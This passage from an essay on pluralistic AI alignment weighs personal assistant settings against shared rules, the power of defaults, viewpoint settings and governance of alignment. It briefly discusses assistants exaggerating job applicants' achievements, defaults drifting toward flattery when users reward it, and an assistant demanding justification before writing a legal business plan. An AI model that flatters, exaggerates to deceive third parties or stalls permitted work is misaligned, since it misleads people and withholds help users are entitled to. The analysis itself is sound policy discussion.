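In the running example, suppose each group's reward depends only on the version of the system it uses. Group 1 then chooses A, group 2 chooses B and group 3 chooses D, for rewards of (10, 10, 9). These rewards dominate those from every option the groups could share. The groups need no welfare function or bargaining, because their preferences don't conflict.

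Now suppose that only groups 1 and 2 use the system, and that group 3 consists of the writers whose stories options A, B and C copy without permission. Group 1 still chooses A and group 2 still chooses B, so each gets 10 and the writers get 1. Personal settings have ended the disagreement between the two groups of users but haven't helped the writers, who would get 9 if everybody used D.

Advice can have the same problem. If someone asks an assistant how to track a partner's phone in secret, the partner has a strong interest in the answer but cannot change the assistant's settings. In a less extreme example from OpenAI, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should write the plan, and asking the user to justify the business first is a violation. That may be the right rule, since the business is legal and advice on starting one is easy to find.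 But smokers and their families also have a stake in the answer, and OpenAI has decided how much their interests count.

Content moderation can only partly be personalized. Each reader of an online forum can have a separate filter for swearing, because hiding a rude post from one reader doesn't hide it from the others. But if a post reveals someone's home address, a personal filter doesn't protect them, because the danger comes from other people seeing it. The moderator needs one rule for everyone about posts like this, so people who disagree about the rule can't all get the one they want.

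Letting users choose their own settings can leave all of them worse off. Imagine that 100 people apply for jobs with the help of an assistant, and each can choose whether it exaggerates their achievements. An applicant who exaggerates gains 5 points, but each of the other 99 loses 0.1 because employers trust applications less. Each applicant therefore does better by exaggerating, whatever the others do. If they all exaggerate, each gains 5 points and loses 9.9. This outcome is Pareto-dominated, because everyone would be 4.9 points better off if nobody exaggerated.

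A personal setting resolves a disagreement to the extent that it affects only the person who chooses it. Very few settings affect nobody else, but an effect as small as a colleague having to read an emoji doesn't justify a vote. A sensible approach is to split decisions where possible, leaving tone and length to each user and making common rules about copying, surveillance and exaggerated claims. Somebody still has to decide which effects on others are serious enough to need a common rule, and the users who would like to ignore those effects shouldn't be the only ones asked.

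### The power of defaults

Even when people can change a setting for themselves, many never do. Retirement saving is the classic example. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported on an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. About 86% took part, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up. Both groups had the same choices, and leaving the plan was easy.

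Defaults in AI systems affect far more people. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) cites an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. A company that offers every point on the Pareto front but starts all users at the same one chooses for a large share of them.

On the day it published the new Model Spec, OpenAI made its GPT-6 model more concise and less flattering for people on its free and Go plans. The main model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Millions of people got a new balance between pleasant and frank answers without asking for it, and the balance each person got depended on their plan.

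Companies have no obvious way to choose a default. OpenAI shortened thinking times because users preferred faster answers, but the same reasoning would support flattery if users reward it. A default based on what people choose will have the same problems as using preferences as a target, while one based on what is good for them can be paternalistic. A default that changes on request, like the conditional behaviour many people in PRISM asked for, can at least satisfy people who would disagree about a fixed rule, if the request is easy to make.

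### Settings that confirm what people already think

A user who can choose an assistant's point of view may choose one that always agrees with them. OpenAI tries to limit this by requiring an explicit request. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the model can adapt its tone to what a user seems to like, but should approach questions objectively unless the user asks for a particular perspective.

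This safeguard is useful because people at least know when they have asked for one side of an argument, but it is limited. Someone can make the request once, in instructions that apply to every later conversation, and then forget about it. The effects may also spread beyond the user. People's political opinions influence how they vote and treat their neighbours, so a viewpoint setting affects others more than an emoji setting does.

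A company could respond by limiting how one-sided an assistant may be, but it would then be deciding what people ought to hear. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish acceptable from unacceptable guidance. An assistant has a user's consent when the user asks it to hold them to their long-term goals, such as hearing the other side before making up their mind. A company that builds in its own goals and nudges users towards them without saying so is imposing its values, even if it means well.

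The new Model Spec takes a similar approach. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model can point out that a user may later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision.

### Alignment as governance

Some researchers conclude that the main problem is institutional. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) starts from the economics of delegation, in which a principal (such as an employer) relies on an agent (such as an employee) to act for them. Delegating to AI can go wrong in three ways: the system's objective may not match what the principal wants, the principal may be unable to see what the system is doing, or there may be several principals who want different things. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the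 others, so a system with a perfectly specified objective can still serve one group at another's expense.

LaCroix's example is software that predicts crime from past arrests. If police have arrested people in some neighbourhoods unfairly often, the software will send officers back to the same places. Engineers could improve the data, but the residents who suffer most from the mistakes have the least power to get them corrected. LaCroix therefore thinks that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what sacrifices, and that institutions have to keep answering these questions as circumstances change. The people affected need a way to contest the answers.

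Laukkonen and colleagues want many centres of oversight instead of a single company or regulator, with communities able to adapt systems to their own values. That would reduce the influence of any one company's defaults. It would help less with shared behaviour, because a community that adopts permissive rules on surveillance can harm people outside it.

A technical researcher can reply that institutions need options to choose from. A citizens' assembly that wants to protect group 3 can't pick D if the developer has trained only A, B and C, and it may not know that D is possible. Methods that cover the Pareto front can give the assembly a range of working models and show what each group would gain or lose if it switched from one to another. LaCroix largely accepts this, describing the governance argument as a complement to technical work, not a replacement.

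The reply is good, but the timing of the institution's involvement matters. An assembly that meets after training can choose only among options shaped by the developer's set of rewards, and the developer may already have discarded D. So the assembly would need a say before training, on whose rewards are included and which limits are fixed, and again once it can see the options. Collective Constitutional AI shows that a company can train a working model on rules the public helped to write.

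An assembly would also have to keep meeting. OpenAI published at least five updates to its Model Spec between September 2025 and October 2026, so rules approved at a single meeting could be out of date within months.
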